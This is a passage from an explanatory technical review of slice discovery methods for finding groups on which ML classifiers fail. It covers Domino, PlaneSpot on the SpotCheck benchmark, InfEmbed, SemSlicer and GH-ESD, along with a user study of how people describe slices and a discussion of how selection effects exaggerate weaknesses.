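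Domino fits 25 clusters by default and returns those where the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of correct labels. In a cluster where 90% of the photos show cars but the model predicts "car" for only 30%, the difference is large. But if a cluster contained 50 cars that the model missed and 50 other objects that it took for cars, both mixes would be half cars, so the difference would be zero even though every prediction was wrong. Domino makes such clusters less likely by starting each one with inputs that share a correct label and a prediction, such as cars that the model missed.

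### Step three: find a phrase

Domino then finds a phrase to describe each slice. It averages the embeddings of the slice's members, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of car interiors might be "a car".

The candidate phrases come from a fixed list. For ImageNet, the researchers inserted each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia into "a photo of ...". For faces, a language model filled the gaps in about thirty templates, and for the medical data the candidates were doctors' reports. If the right description is not on the list, Domino returns the closest alternative.

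In natural images, the correct name of the slice, or a synonym, ranked first for 34.7% of rare slices, 41.0% of correlation slices and 39.0% of slices with wrong labels. It was in the top ten for between 48.7% and 57.4% of each kind. These are good results for a choice among thousands of phrases, but a user who reads only the first phrase will usually get a different name from the one the researchers had in mind. A wrong phrase can also mislead. Konforti and colleagues applied this step to a group of women whom a classifier had mistaken for men, and one of the keywords it produced was "man".

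### Which parts of Domino helped

Eyuboglu and colleagues compared different embeddings while keeping the mixture model fixed. On simulated models for natural images, mean precision-at-10 was 0.570 with CLIP, about 0.48 with BiT, a large network trained on images without text, and about 0.34 with an untrained network. The untrained network presumably scored as high as it did because the mixture model also uses the labels and predictions.

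On trained models for natural images, CLIP was no better than BiT. Both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 points, which suggests that the main benefit came from a large, general-purpose network rather than from training with text. The classifier's features were much more competitive on correlation slices, where the model relies on the misleading feature and so represents it, as with the chest drains. Training with text helped more on EEG recordings, where it raised the score on simulated models from 0.532 to 0.697 and also improved results on trained models.

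The researchers then gave every method the same embeddings to compare only their clustering steps. On rare slices and slices with wrong labels in natural images, Domino's mixture model scored 0.639, and GEORGE came second with less than half that score.

On correlation slices, a much simpler method performed best. It groups the inputs by correct label and prediction, as in a confusion matrix. A yes-or-no task gives four groups: hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. This works here because a strong spurious correlation concentrates the errors in the hidden slice. Suppose 10,000 people in the photos wear no tie, and 300 of them wear glasses. If the model wrongly reports a tie for half of those 300 and for 0.5% of the others, it makes 150 false alarms on people with glasses and about 49 on everyone else. About three quarters of the false alarms then belong to the hidden slice.

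A list of false alarms, like a list of all the errors, is not a useful slice, though. Since such a list can beat Domino on the most common kind of test, a slice can score well on precision-at-10 without being useful.

### Later methods on the same tests

Two later teams reran the benchmark and reported better results than Domino's. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) estimated how much removing each training example would change the loss on each test input, then clustered test inputs with similar patterns. They aimed to group errors that have the same cause, even if the images look different. One of their slices mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks, apparently because the model confused snakes with clock hands. Unlike Domino, the method needs the training data and access to the model's internals.

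Yu and colleagues instead searched for a group of fixed size with a high total loss and many near-neighbour links between its members. The table gives both reruns' precision-at-10 on natural images.

| Cause of the weak slice | Domino, rerun by Wang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues' method | Domino, rerun by Yu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
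| Correlation | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Wrong labels | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Both newer methods beat Domino in every row, but Domino's own scores differ by 8 to 13 points between the two reruns, which is about as large as most of the improvements. The kind of slice that is hardest for Domino also differs between the reruns. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tests, since Yu and colleagues used only 886 of them, and part from settings such as $\gamma$. We can't tell from these figures which of the two newer methods is better.

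Wang and colleagues also question Domino's dependence on CLIP for data unlike CLIP's training images. Their results on chest X-rays, where Domino used embeddings made for X-rays, were mixed on this point. Their method beat Domino by 18 points on rare slices but by only 2 on correlation slices.

### What a 36% success rate means

Domino identified 36% of the slices in the 1,235 tests, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. These percentages depend on the precision the researchers required to count a slice as identified. They were also measured on slices that someone had already labelled, which may be easier or harder to find than the unlabelled ones a developer worries about.

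Taken at face value, the figure means Domino misses nearly two out of three weak slices. If a model had three weak slices, each with an independent 36% chance of discovery, Domino would find all three about 5% of the time and none about 26% of the time. The real odds are probably worse, because Plumb and colleagues note that the benchmark plants only one weakness in each model, and in their own experiments methods found a smaller share when a model had several.

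An unremarkable result is also weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has one serious weak slice, runs Domino, and finds nothing worrying. Even if Domino never raised a false alarm, with a 36% success rate this result would lower that chance only to 39%. Domino does return meaningless groups, and one of the six slices that Eyuboglu and colleagues showed for the car detector had no common theme. A developer has to look through all the slices and decide which ones matter, without the hidden record that identifies the best slice in a benchmark test.

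Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give people a false sense of security while their models fail on important slices the tool missed. They add that embeddings trained on web images and text may reflect social biases, and ask whether this makes weaknesses on some under-represented groups harder to find. These tools also can't find a slice that is absent from the validation data.

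The Domino paper recommends continuing to run standard evaluations on representative test sets with accurate labels. When a developer can name a group in advance, such as young children in a hospital's records, labeling enough examples and measuring the error rate directly is more reliable than waiting for Domino to find the group.

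## SpotCheck: models with every failure group known

Researchers using the Domino benchmark cannot tell false alarms from real weaknesses that nobody labelled in models trained on photographs. They would have to list every coherent group in the data and measure the model's accuracy on each, which is impossible for photographs. Plumb and colleagues built the SpotCheck benchmark from artificial images simple enough to describe completely, so researchers can count false alarms as well as missed groups.

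### Planting blindspots with wrong labels

Each SpotCheck image has a background and some mix of squares, rectangles, circles and text. The classifier's task is to detect squares. Almost every feature has two possible values. A background is white or grey and plain or speckled, and an object is blue or orange, solid or striped, and normal-sized or small. For each dataset, a program chooses six to eight features to vary at random and keeps the rest fixed.

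The program then defines one to three blindspots, each as a combination of five to seven feature values. For example, "an orange striped square and some text on a speckled background" specifies five values: the background's texture, the square's presence, colour and texture, and the presence of text. Every training image in a blindspot has the wrong label, so the network learns to give the wrong answer for such images. The test images all have correct labels.

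Plumb and colleagues checked that each model had learned the planted blindspots and no others. Accuracy was near zero inside the blindspots and 99% outside, so any other group on which a model failed would have to be small. A combination of seven two-valued features describes only about 1 image in 128, or 0.8%, so a model could fail on one unplanned combination and still pass the check.

Milder ways of planting a blindspot were much less reliable. In a trial with 50 sets of blindspots, mislabelling half the images in each blindspot worked for 36 sets, and mislabelling 30% worked for only 5. Leaving each blindspot's images out of the training data never worked. The training data still contained the same shapes, colours and textures in other combinations, which was presumably enough for the model to handle the missing one.

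The program also avoids sets of blindspots that have two equally good descriptions. If a model fails on all orange squares and on striped blue squares, one could equally say that it fails on all striped squares and on solid orange squares. A method that returned the latter two groups would have found every failure, but neither planted blindspot would count as found. To prevent this, the program requires any two blindspots to have different values for at least two of the same features.

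### Discovery rate and false discovery rate

A returned group belongs to a blindspot if at least 80% of its images come from that blindspot. The method covers a blindspot if all the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the blindspot's images. For a blindspot $B$ and returned groups $R_1, R_2, \dots$, this condition is

$$\frac{\left|\left(\bigcup_{k \,:\, |R_k \cap B|/|R_k| \,\ge\, 0.8} R_k\right) \cap B\right|}{|B|} \;\ge\; 0.8 .$$

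The discovery rate is the share of a model's blindspots that the method covers. The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that don't belong to any blindspot.

Suppose a model fails on zebras, and the test set contains 100 photos of them, 40 with people and 60 without. A method returns three groups.

| Returned group | Photos | Zebra photos | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras with people | 40 | 36 | 0.90 |
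| Zebras without people | 50 | 48 | 0.96 |
| Animals on grassland | 30 | 12 | 0.40 |

Neither zebra group contains 80% of the zebra photos, but together they contain 84%, so they cover the blindspot. A user who sees both can conclude that the model has trouble with zebras in general. If the model also failed on elephants and no group matched them, the discovery rate would be 0.5.

The grassland group is a false discovery, but the false discovery rate might not count it, because the rate includes only the top-ranked groups that the method needs to reach its discovery rate. If the grassland group ranks last, the rate is 0, and if it ranks higher, the rate is 1/3. The calculation also leaves out models for which the method covered no blindspot. A user who doesn't know when to stop reading the list will probably see more false groups than the rate suggests.

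### PlaneSpot: clustering on a two-dimensional map

Clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions, but Plumb and colleagues noticed that few earlier methods took advantage of this. Their method, PlaneSpot, has five steps.

1. Take the test images of one class, such as the images with squares, and record the model's last hidden layer for each.
2. Compress each record to two numbers with scvis, a technique that biologists use to identify cell types, and rescale both numbers to run from 0 to 1. The images now lie on a flat map.
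3. Append the model's confidence in the correct class as a third number, multiplied by a small weight.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the three numbers, with a standard criterion to choose the number of clusters.
5. Rank the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

Clusters rank highest when they have both a high error rate and many errors. A cluster with 40 errors among 50 images scores 0.8 × 40 = 32, while one with 10 errors among 10 images scores 10 and one with 60 errors among 600 images scores 6.

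PlaneSpot's discovery rate depends on both the confidence and the number of dimensions in the map. On the 20 models that Plumb and colleagues used for tuning, the rate was 0.57 without the confidence and 0.95 when the confidence was included with a weight of 0.025. On another 50 models, the rate was about 0.85 when the map had two or four dimensions and 0.53 when it had sixteen.

A tester could assign a new labelled image to a cluster, but, as with Domino, the image may move to another cluster when the model changes.

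### Results on shapes and on photographs

Plumb and colleagues compared PlaneSpot with Domino, Spotlight and Barlow on 100 SpotCheck models, allowing each method to return ten groups per model. Barlow fits a decision tree to features from a separate network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input.

They then repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a large collection with labelled objects. The models had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. Some blindspots consisted of one kind of object, such as zebras, and others depended on a second object, such as elephants with people. The researchers again planted the blindspots with wrong labels. Only 65 of the 90 models learned every intended blindspot, and the results cover only those models. The researchers also lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5.

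| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

There is no false discovery rate for COCO because these models probably have natural blindspots that nobody has listed.

Every method did much worse on photographs, even though the lower thresholds made success easier. One likely reason is that the planted weaknesses were milder. A COCO blindspot qualified if the model detected the object 20 percentage points less often inside it than outside, whereas the SpotCheck models failed on almost every image in a blindspot. Photos of zebras also vary in far more ways than drawings of squares, so they are less likely to form one tight cluster. A method may also have returned a natural blindspot, for which it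 got no credit. Plumb and colleagues add that the settings they used were probably not the best for each model.

The choice of embedding explains part of the change in ranking. Domino uses CLIP, which was trained on web photos that look more like COCO's photos than SpotCheck's coloured shapes. When Plumb and colleagues ran Domino on SpotCheck with the model's own features instead of CLIP's, its discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80, about the same as Spotlight's.

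A smaller experiment on OpenImages, another photo collection, gave higher discovery rates, from 0.39 for Barlow to 0.61 for PlaneSpot. The task was also easier, because each blindspot was a single kind of bird, such as ducks, and a method had to find only 30% of its photos.

### What makes discovery harder

When a SpotCheck model had two or three blindspots instead of one, all four methods covered a smaller share of them and had higher false discovery rates. Fixing only the known blindspots can do harm. Plumb and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixing one blindspot often made a model worse on others.

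More specific blindspots were also harder to find for every method except Spotlight. Each extra feature in a blindspot's definition roughly halves the number of images that match it, so more specific blindspots are also smaller.

These two factors were correlated on COCO, because models with several planted blindspots were less likely to learn the specific ones. Specific blindspots made up 54% of those learned by models with one blindspot and 40% of those learned by models with three. Plumb and colleagues therefore trained new sets of models in which only one factor varied, and both effects remained. Domino did better than PlaneSpot on models with one broad blindspot, while PlaneSpot did better on models with several blindspots.

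This may help explain PlaneSpot's poor results on the Domino benchmark, which scores one weakness per model. When Yu and colleagues ran four methods on it, PlaneSpot came last, with a precision-at-10 between 18% and 29% depending on the cause of the weakness. They also used CLIP embeddings, whereas PlaneSpot normally uses the model's own features.

Performance also depended on the kind of feature that defined the blindspot. All the methods did worse on blindspots that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. Image classifiers usually learn to recognise an object wherever it appears, so their internal representations may carry little information about position. PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the model's own representation, were less sensitive to the kind of feature than Domino and Barlow.

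The settings also had a large effect. Spotlight's discovery rate was 0.49 with a minimum weight of 0.5% of the dataset, 0.88 at 1% and 2%, and 0.48 at 4%. Even between 1% and 2%, Spotlight differed in how well it found blindspots of different specificity, so there may be no single best value for a model with several blindspots. As with Domino's $\gamma$, a developer needs known blindspots to tune these settings well, and Plumb and colleagues had them in their 20 tuning models.

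### Merged groups

To find out why the methods missed blindspots, Plumb and colleagues checked where the images in each missed blindspot had ended up. Some were in groups that belonged to the blindspot but were too small to cover it. Others were in merged groups, which consist mostly of blindspot images but mix two or more blindspots. The rest were either in impure groups, which contain too many images from outside any blindspot, or not returned by the method at all.

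| Method | In a correct group | In a merged group | In an impure group | Not returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0% | 57% | 42% | 0% |
| Spotlight | 46% | 33% | 4% | 13% |
| Domino | 38% | 36% | 24% | 0% |
| Barlow | 15% | 39% | 44% | 2% |

Merging separate blindspots into one group was a large part of the problem for all four methods. If a group contains 50 images from each of two blindspots, its precision is 0.5 for both, so it covers neither. It counts as a false discovery, although the model fails on nearly every image in it. A developer who looked at the group would learn that something was wrong but might struggle to describe it or might describe it too broadly.

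The clustering step, rather than the embedding, usually caused the merging. Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's maps for the ten models where merging was worst, and in eight of them a person could easily see the blindspots as separate areas. A developer who saw the map and redrew the boundaries might therefore recover some of the missed groups.

### InfEmbed: errors with the same cause

InfEmbed, the method that Wang and colleagues ran on the Domino benchmark, clusters test inputs by how much each training example affects them. For a training example $z'$ and a test example $z$, the estimated effect, or influence, is

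$$I(z', z) = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

Here $\nabla L$ lists how the loss on an example responds to a small change in each of the network's weights. $H$ describes the curvature of the loss, and its inverse converts the removal of $z'$ into an estimated shift in the weights.

Each test image therefore has a list of influences with one entry for every training image. These lists are too long to cluster directly, so InfEmbed gives each image an embedding of 100 numbers. The embeddings are chosen so that the dot product of any two approximates the influence of one image on the other. Test images with similar embeddings have similar lists of influences. K-means then groups the embeddings into slices.

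If the calculation uses only the network's last layer, the similarity between two images is

$$\big[(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p')\big]\,\big[x^{\top}x'\big],$$

where $x$ is the image's features, $p$ is the model's probabilities for each class, and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Take images with identical features, so that the second bracket is 1, and a task with two classes. If the model gives 90% to the wrong class on two images of the same class, their similarity is 1.62. If the two images belong to different classes and the model is 90% wrong on both, it is −1.62. Between one of these errors and a correct prediction of the same class made with 95% confidence, it is only 0.09. InfEmbed thus separates different types of error without a setting like Domino's $\gamma$.

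It also tends to separate errors from correct predictions on similar inputs. On a news classifier that made 475 errors, Wang and colleagues examined nine slices with a combined accuracy of 3%. These slices contained 92% of the errors and only about 14 correctly classified articles. One slice held 45 business articles that the model had misclassified as world news, perhaps because they named countries, and none that it had classified correctly, so the selection effect is probably strong here.

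InfEmbed can also help find the cause of a model's errors on a slice, by listing the training examples that most harm its predictions there. Wang and colleagues tested this on X-rays used to estimate bone age. They added an artificial mark, such as a tag or a stripe, to every training image from one age group and left the test images unmarked. The model then failed on test images from that group, and InfEmbed returned them as a slice. About 80% of the most harmful training examples were marked images. The developer still has to work out which feature of those images caused the failure.

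On SpotCheck, Wang and colleagues report a discovery rate of 0.91 for InfEmbed and 0.85 for PlaneSpot. The difference is smaller than the standard error of 0.09 on InfEmbed's score, so it doesn't establish that InfEmbed is better at finding blindspots. InfEmbed also had a higher false discovery rate, at 0.15 compared with 0.07. They used a simpler version of the benchmark, with four varying features instead of six to eight, which limits how specific a blindspot can be. The discovery rates they list for Spotlight, Domino and Barlow are identical to the original ones, so they may have copied these instead of running the methods on the simpler version.

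No newer SpotCheck scores seem to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *GH-ESD* (2025), which looks for weaknesses in models that locate objects in images, explains that recall depends heavily on the rule for matching slices, which is why earlier work has mainly reported precision among the top-ranked members. Konforti and colleagues report purity as well as precision-at-10, but neither score penalises a method for returning extra groups that match nothing.

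### Estimating false alarms on real data

Researchers can estimate false alarms without a complete list of blindspots if they test each discovery on new data. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), a verifier draws fresh inputs for each discovery and counts how many show the predicted behaviour. A discovery counts as false if chance alone would produce a result at least that strong more than 5% of the time. For example, if a model normally fails on 10% of inputs, a discovery would pass with five failures among 20 fresh inputs, because chance would produce five or more only 4.3% of the time. It would not pass with four, because chance would produce four or more 13.3% of the time. A real but small weakness can therefore count as false when the sample is small.

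*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reports that an automatic search found groups with error rates of 85–93% on LongBench v2, a public benchmark for language models. The paper's procedure compares possible explanations of the errors with decoys, then tests them on held-out data. It confirmed none of the explanations. In a related analysis, the strongest candidate's apparent effect shrank from −0.36 to −0.05 on held-out data. The search had probably exaggerated the effect, though the true effect may not be zero.

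These checks can't show how many real weaknesses a method missed. For that, researchers still need models whose weaknesses they know.

### Planted and natural blindspots

Plumb and colleagues call it an open question whether blindspots planted with wrong labels differ from natural ones, but there are good reasons to think they do. A SpotCheck model has to learn the exact combination of features that marks the blindspot to give the wrong answer there, so its internal features probably separate those images well. This favours PlaneSpot and Spotlight. The model also fails on nearly every image in the blindspot, so a method can't exaggerate the error rate by returning only the failures.

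The COCO results don't settle the question, because Plumb and colleagues planted those blindspots with wrong labels too. A group's absence from the training data is a common natural cause of failure, but SpotCheck provides no evidence about such groups, because leaving images out never produced a blindspot.

Natural blindspots can be much milder than those in SpotCheck, where the failure is near-total. Earlier researchers had found that an image classifier relied on hands to recognise tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for photos. Plumb and colleagues mapped the model's features in two dimensions, and the weakness seemed to be underwater photos instead. They collected 40 new photos each of tench held by people, in nets and underwater, and the model recognised 40, 39 and 35 of them respectively. Five errors in 40 is weak evidence of a blindspot. Other natural blindspots had blurred edges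 on the map, and one, frisbees without dogs or people, looked more like scattered outliers than a cluster, so a Gaussian mixture would probably miss it.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on software that turns questions into database queries. The checks blocked between 70% and 100% of planted errors, depending on the type, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced by itself. The figures for planted errors are inflated, because the checks had already blocked at least a third of the same answers before anyone planted an error in them. Slice discovery is a different task, but a similar gap could appear wherever researchers plant the kinds of error that their tools look for.

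The ranking of methods may also change when no weakness is planted. Yu and colleagues tested a hair-colour classifier with no planted weakness that was 76.4% accurate on blond people. Within that group, its accuracy was 68.4% on the worst subgroup PlaneSpot found, 34.6% on Domino's and 26.3% on Spotlight's, though again PlaneSpot was probably not using the model's own features. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, the four researchers who built SpotCheck ran PlaneSpot and Domino on a COCO model with no planted weaknesses and asked people to describe the weaknesses they saw. The descriptions were correct 73% of the time for Domino's slices and 49% of the time for PlaneSpot's, the reverse of the order on planted COCO blindspots. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result gives developers no reason to prefer PlaneSpot because of its SpotCheck score.

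## A user study: do people draw correct conclusions from slices?

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which 15 computer science students described slices of COCO photos produced by Domino and PlaneSpot. Earlier studies had mostly tested whether people could find a description that fit a slice. This experiment also tested whether the model did badly on the group that people described. A developer has to put a slice into words before acting on it, for example by collecting more photos of stop signs in snow, and that effort is wasted if the model already handles snow well.

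### Sixty slices and 180 descriptions

Johnson and colleagues used five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each one, they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot, and four random samples of photos in which the model had missed the object. This gave 60 slices, 20 from each source.

Each participant saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source each came from. A slice appeared as 20 photos, with red borders around the ones the model got wrong. Participants also saw 40 random photos of the same object, so they knew what ordinary examples looked like. For each slice, they described one group on which the model seemed to fail, marked the photos that fit, and rated how hard the description was to write. Each slice had three participants describe it, giving 180 descriptions in total.

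In a pilot, some people's descriptions joined two groups with "or", such as silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with a striped animal. The final instructions ruled this out, so participants could not fully describe merged groups like those common on SpotCheck.

The researchers asked people for descriptions because automatic ones can be meaningless. For example, *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) excluded the Domino phrase "a photo of munitions and broom" from a comparison because no related image turned up in LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images.

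### Checking the descriptions on other photos

Finding every photo that fit each of the 180 descriptions would have taken too long, so Johnson and colleagues used samples. They ranked the photos of each object by how closely CLIP matched them to the description, looked through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that fit. They wrote rules for borderline cases. For "people feeding a giraffe", a photo of someone standing near a giraffe without food did not count. They didn't know which method had produced each slice.

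A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on photos matching it was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a comparison sample of photos of the same object. The researchers dropped any description for which they found fewer than 15 matching photos, which left 136 of the 180. They dropped 9 of the 60 descriptions of random errors, but at least 16 of the 60 for each slice discovery method, perhaps because those descriptions were more specific. The study therefore provides less evidence about narrow groups.

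The choice of comparison sample also matters, because CLIP tends to select clear, typical views. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photos closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photos. In the main analysis, the researchers compared each description's photos with a set of 100 chosen this way, so that both samples had a similar bias. They then repeated the analysis in two other ways.

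| How the researchers checked the descriptions | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 35% correct | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Same photos, compared with all photos of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Photos ranked by how much better they fit the description than the object's name, compared with all photos of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

Domino came first in all three analyses, and its advantage over random errors was statistically significant in each. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors was never significant, and Domino's lead over PlaneSpot was significant only in the last analysis.

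These tests treated the descriptions as independent, but they weren't fully independent because three people described each slice. Each method also supplied only 20 slices, so the evidence for Domino is somewhat weaker than the tests suggest. Even with Domino, people reached a wrong conclusion 27% of the time in the main analysis.

The overall share of correct descriptions varied from 37% to 68%, depending on how the researchers checked them. The last method in the table is better at finding photos that fit a description. Without it, a search for "a giraffe with zebras" may return photos with a very clear giraffe and no zebra. In a trial with five descriptions, the method raised the share of retrieved photos that fit from 48% to 75%. But the model's accuracy on the photos that fit fell from 47% to 30%, so two samples that both match a description can still give different estimates of the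 model's accuracy on the group.

### Coherence and agreement

Slices from both methods were more coherent than random samples of errors. On average, a participant's description fit 12.9 of the 20 photos for Domino, 12.8 for PlaneSpot and 8.8 for the random samples. Participants also found both methods' slices easier to describe than the random samples. The two methods' slices were about equally coherent, but participants' descriptions of Domino's slices were more often correct.

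Coherence didn't predict correctness for individual slices either. Johnson and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are near 0 when two quantities are unrelated. The number of matching photos had a correlation of 0.08 with the size of the accuracy gap and 0.06 with whether the description was correct. Among descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the two methods' slices. About 85 descriptions are too few to rule out a weak link, such as a true correlation of 0.2, but a link that weak would be little help to a developer deciding whether to believe a slice.

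People also described the same slice differently. All three readers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the two methods' slices, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed. The rule for equivalence was lenient, since two descriptions counted as the same if either of two annotators thought so.

Some of the differences were probably small. Under the annotators' instructions, "children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" count as different groups, because a photo can show a child beside broccoli that nobody is eating. Even this difference matters to a tester, because the two phrases select different photos and can give different error rates.

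The participants were students who knew machine learning, and the photos showed everyday objects. A radiologist looking at X-rays may notice features that a student would miss. The participants also saw only 20 photos from each slice, and several wanted to see more.

### How a slice can exaggerate a weakness

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photos of zebras with people, and the model is right on 900 of them. A slice discovery method shows a developer a slice made up of 20 of the 100 failures. The slice is coherent, and the developer correctly describes it as "zebras with people". The model's accuracy is 0% on the slice but 90% on the whole group. If the model is also 90% accurate on other photos of zebras, the group isn't a weakness.

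Johnson and colleagues suggest that this selection effect explains why coherent slices were no more reliable, but they didn't test this. One other possibility is that participants picked the wrong one of several features the inputs shared. In a slice of men wearing glasses, for example, a user might conclude that the model fails on men when it fails on people with glasses.

A slice can mislead even if it includes some successes. Let $e$ be the group's true error rate, and suppose a method is $r$ times as likely to include a failure as a success. The error rate in the slice is then about

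$$\frac{re}{re + (1-e)}.$$

For the zebras, $e$ is 0.1. If failures are nine times as likely as successes to be included, the slice has an error rate of 50%, five times the true rate.

Medical researchers face a related problem when they search trial data for patients who respond unusually to a treatment. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) explains that the search picks a subgroup because its estimated effect is extreme, so the estimate tends to be inflated (the "winner's curse"). Slice discovery can likewise pick out groups on which the model did badly by chance.

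New data can correct for that kind of bad luck, but may not correct for missing successes. If a slicing function uses the model's predictions, as Domino's does, it can favour failures among the new photos too, and the slice will then look just as weak as before. A developer therefore needs the complete slice from the new data, or a random sample of it.

The selection effect also makes a slice a poor regression class. Suppose a tester saves the 20 zebra failures and runs the next version of the model on them. The old model scored 0% on these photos, so the new one can't do worse. If the new model fixes 50 of the 100 old failures but gets 50 of the 900 previously correct photos wrong (negative flips), accuracy on the whole group stays at 90%. On the saved photos, it rises to about 50%. The tester sees a large improvement but none of the negative flips, because the saved photos are all old failures.

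### SemSlicer: collecting the complete slice

Several participants in the user study wanted to search for other photos that fit their descriptions. *VibE* (2025) presents a tool that includes such a search, and all six experts who tried it found it valuable for checking their hypotheses, but that doesn't show that their conclusions were more accurate. The students in the user study found PlaneSpot's slices easier to describe than random errors, yet their descriptions were not significantly more accurate. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also search for counter-evidence, such as photos that fit the description but that the model gets right.

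For text, Yang, Hong and colleagues go further in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* with SemSlicer, a tool that tries to collect the complete slice for any phrase. Suppose a developer suspects that a filter for toxic comments wrongly flags comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss a comment that mentions only Saudi Arabia. SemSlicer turns the developer's phrase into a yes-or-no question, and a language model answers it for every comment in the dataset.

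The user can choose how much effort to spend on the question. In the most accurate automatic version, SemSlicer picks eight varied comments from the dataset, a large model (GPT-4 Turbo) answers the question for each one, and a smaller model uses these answers as examples when it labels the rest. A person can also edit the question. For 6,000 comments, one slice costs $1.69 without human editing and $9.56 with it, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers.

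Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 known groups. They scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. Recall is the share of the group's true members that the slice contains.

| Texts | Known groups | F1, automatic | F1, with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck: sentences written to test hate-speech filters | 7 | 85% | 89% |
| AdaTest: sentences written to test hotel-review software | 6 | 79% | 85% |
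| Amazon product reviews | 5 | 67% | 74% |
| CivilComments: online comments | 8 | 57% | 59% |
| Average over all 26 groups | | 72% | 76% |

F1 was lowest on the online comments, which are the closest to what a deployed filter would receive. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the original labels. Yang and colleagues read 40 comments that SemSlicer had added to four of these groups and judged that the crowdworkers had missed 24 that belonged there. One of the 24 referred to gay people through the word "Pride".

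The researchers then asked whether the slices were accurate enough to reveal weaknesses. According to the original labels, the tested models did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 groups. The automatic version found all seven and wrongly flagged one other. This is a good result, but with only seven groups, a tool that finds just two thirds of such weaknesses would still have about a 6% chance of finding them all.

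The measured size of a weakness was less reliable. On comments about gay people, the toxicity filter's accuracy was 10.7 points below average with the original labels and 5.7 points below with SemSlicer's. Comments wrongly included in a group can hide part of a weakness in this way. SemSlicer doesn't use the tested model's predictions, so it has no built-in tendency to select inputs that model gets wrong. But its labeling model and the tested model may still make errors on the same ambiguous texts, which could bias the slice in either direction.

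SemSlicer also depends on someone having the right hypothesis and wording it well. In a case study, a researcher asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "he" or "she". The researcher realised only after seeing these results that the texts they wanted were about power imbalances between men and women.

SemSlicer's rule is useful for regression testing because it stays the same when the tested model changes. The smaller model is open source and, with Yang and colleagues' settings, gives the same answers whenever it receives the same prompt. However, the tester has to save the exact prompt. When the researchers had a language model write the question five times for each HateCheck group, F1 for a single group varied by as much as 14 points.

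### GH-ESD: testing for a trend

A detector can find four faces in a photo and miss a fifth, so a slice of whole photos may mix successes and failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced *SliceLens*, a method that examines individual objects instead, and later renamed it GH-ESD. It generates its own hypotheses and works on models that detect objects or trace their outlines (segmentation).

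1. A language model lists situations in which the detector might fail, such as bicycles at night. A model that handles both images and text describes individual objects in a sample of photos, and the language model turns their features into more phrases, such as "bicycle obscured by a person".
2. For each phrase, the image-and-text model answers whether a marked region of a photo fits. GH-ESD converts the model's raw scores for the two possible answers, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, into a matching score between 0 and 1:

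$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

3. GH-ESD keeps the phrase only if the detector's errors become more frequent as the matching score rises.

To test for this trend, GH-ESD takes the objects whose score exceeds a threshold and fits a straight line to their error rates. It repeats this with other thresholds and records the steepest upward slope. If the error rate is 20% at a score of 0.5, 35% at 0.7 and 50% at 0.9, the slope is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. GH-ESD keeps the phrase if the steepest slope exceeds a limit the user sets. For the zebras, the error rate is 10% whether or not people are present, so the line is flat and GH-ESD should reject the phrase. In Zhang and colleagues' example, bicycles that better fit "bicycle at night" had fewer errors, so GH-ESD rejected that phrase and kept "bicycle obscured by a person".

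The test uses successes as well as failures, which guards against the selection effect. Its result can still be wrong by chance because of another form of the winner's curse: the steepest of several estimated slopes tends to be steeper than the true slope, especially when few objects have high scores.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark to evaluate the method. Experts looked at the errors of five models on about 12,000 photos and defined 42 weaknesses, half for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators spent 1,500 hours finding the objects that belonged to each weakness. On this benchmark, the trend test did modestly better than keeping phrases with a high error rate. Its F1 score for choosing the right phrases was 3.7% higher on average and depended less on the choice of limit.

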